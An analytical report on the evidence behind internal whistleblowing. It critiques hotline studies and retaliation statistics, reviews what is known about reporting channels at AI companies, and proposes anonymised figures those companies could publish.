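A company that receives many reports might have a lot of misconduct or a workforce that trusts the hotline. To find out which is more common, Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active if, for example, it received more reports and the reports contained more information.

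In the 2018 version of *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch found that companies with more active internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A company whose use of the system was one standard deviation above average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch concluded that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to address problems early. This is plausible, since a manager who learns of harassment can stop it before the victim hires a lawyer.

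Good management could explain why companies with more hotline reports face fewer lawsuits, even if the hotlines had no effect. Suppose well-run companies get three reports per 100 staff each year and face two lawsuits, while badly run ones get one report and face four. The companies with more reports would have half as many lawsuits, but persuading staff at a badly run company to file more reports would not prevent any. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch also reported that companies with more active systems were typically older and more profitable. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but adjusting for whether managers listen is much harder.

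A better test would be for a vendor to promote its hotline at randomly chosen client sites and compare them with the rest. Until somebody does this, the study is decent evidence that a high number of reports is not a bad sign, but weak evidence that getting more reports will improve a company. The first conclusion is useful because many leadership teams told Stubben and Welch that their goal was zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling anyone about the hotline.

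The ACFE found that the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 at organisations with a formal reporting system, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. Reporting systems may well catch fraud sooner, but they may also uncover small frauds that would otherwise go undetected. That would lower the median loss even if large frauds cost just as much as before.

### The claim that over 90% of retaliation cases involve internal reporters

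AIWI warned OpenAI staff that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and added that reporting internally "may actually increase that risk". The figure comes from a January 2024 working paper by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and staff at his firm. Kohn, Petit and colleagues summarised it in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*.

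Kohn and colleagues examined reported court and agency decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two financial laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act. In the 102 cases where it was clear how the employee had reported, 91% of employees had reported only inside the company, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both. In a smaller set of 19 cases where the employee won a ruling that the retaliation was illegal, 18 employees had reported only internally. This may be the source of the 95% figure AIWI used in its comments on Anthropic's policy.

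Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation", but their 102 cases can't show this because they leave out everyone who reported and suffered no retaliation. If most people report internally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporters even if reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally.

Comparing the risks of each route requires knowing how many reporters use it, and estimates vary a lot. National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty* reports that about 85% of people who had received SEC awards had first raised their concerns internally. But *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only 50% had done so in lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government.

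In the 102 cases, 95% of employees had reported internally at some point, or 19 for every one who had not. The table shows that ratio divided by the same ratio among all reporters.

| Share of all reporters who report internally at some point | Their risk of ending up in such a case, relative to people who go only to the government |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 times as high |
| 85% | 3.4 times as high |
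| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

The same 102 cases are therefore consistent with internal reporting being much more dangerous than external reporting, or somewhat safer. The true share of whistleblowers who report internally is probably above 85%, because that figure covers only people who received SEC awards. All of them went to the SEC, so the figure leaves out people who told only their manager.

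The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Until the 2018 *Digital Realty* ruling, judges disagreed about whether the Dodd-Frank Act covered purely internal reports, so courts had more to rule on in cases involving them. Disputes that ended in a private settlement or arbitration may have left no decision to count.

None of this shows the absolute risk of retaliation. If 91 people suffered retaliation out of 1,000 who reported internally, the risk would be 9%, but if 100,000 had reported, it would be 0.09%. NAVEX's clients received about 28,000 reports of retaliation in 2025, or 1.2% of all the reports they received, and confirmed 16% of those they were able to judge. These figures are also a poor guide to the risk, because the employers were judging themselves and people punished for using a hotline may not want to use it again.

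AIWI's advice to see a lawyer first is still sensible, but gaps in the law and in company policies are better reasons for it than the 90% figure.

### What is known about AI companies

No published survey shows how many AI company staff have seen a serious danger, or what share of them reported it. In 2026, AIWI started a survey of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey, which Coventry University's ethics board approved, covers the concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page gave no results in June 2026, and none are known to have come out since.

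The results will need careful reading when they arrive. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and people who fear their employer less likely. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI checks for impostors partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI says it will not rank the companies, which removes one reason for staff to exaggerate or flatter. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete and move through the survey. The promise may only mean that AIWI doesn't collect internet addresses, but it should explain the difference to people who have reason to worry about being traced.

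AIWI has also reviewed the cases of six publicly named AI whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, who says Google pushed her out after a dispute about a research paper. According to AIWI, all six tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in every case. But the review covers only well-known cases, so it leaves out people who reported internally and were ignored, or who got the problem fixed quietly. The changes may also have had other causes.

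The companies have published almost nothing about the results of their channels. The Future of Life Institute asks whether they regularly measure outcomes, speed, appeals, the share of anonymous reports, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. In winter 2025 it gave all eight companies in its index 0 out of 10 on this question, though some may measure these things privately. AIWI found no performance indicators in OpenAI's 2026 policy. The yearly summaries due from California's Attorney General won't show how company channels perform, because they will cover only reports made to that office.

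### Figures a company could publish without exposing anyone

California law requires large frontier developers to share covered employees' anonymous reports with their directors every quarter, so these developers must have at least some of the data. The table lists six figures that would give staff most of the information they need.

| Figure, once a year for the whole company | How to calculate it | How to read it |
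|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports through every channel, divided by headcount and multiplied by 100 | NAVEX's median is 1.65; a number near zero may mean that staff don't know or trust the channels |
| Share that were anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | A sharp rise may mean that staff have become more afraid |
| Time to close a case | Median number of days | NAVEX's median is 28; complex cases should take longer |
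| Share confirmed | Confirmed reports divided by all closed ones, including those closed for lack of information | A very low share may mean weak reports or weak investigations |
| Anonymous reporters who returned | Those who logged back in at least once, divided by all of them | NAVEX's median is 31% |
| Named reporters who left within a year | Their rate of leaving, next to the rate for all staff | A large gap may point to retaliation |

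A company should publish a figure only if it is based on at least ten reports or, for the last row, ten people. There is some precedent for ten. The ACFE gives no median or average loss for categories with fewer than ten responses, and NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, though it does so for statistical accuracy.

At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 3,000 staff would get about 50 reports a year. That is enough for most of the table, but not for a breakdown by team. If only six reports concerned AI safety, the company should not publish that number. It also should not publish the total of 50 alongside a count of 44 for everything else, because readers could work out the six by subtraction. It could write "fewer than ten", which also covers zero, or wait and publish a three-year total.

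A figure based on ten reports doesn't protect the people who made them if they all come from a team of eleven. The company should therefore calculate every figure for the whole workforce and avoid publishing shares of 0% or 100%, which reveal the same fact about everyone in the group. For example, if it published that all reports about a particular model were named, a manager would know that the case files contain the name of whoever complained about it.

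The last figure in the table would be the most valuable to someone deciding whether to report, but it is the hardest to interpret. If 20 people report under their own names and four leave within a year, their rate of leaving is double the 10% rate for all staff. But four or more departures would happen by chance about 13% of the time even without retaliation. Some may also have left because they were unhappy about the problem they reported. Several companies could give their numbers to an outside body that publishes only the combined rate. If 20 of 100 reporters left, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, though the combined rate would not show which company was responsible.
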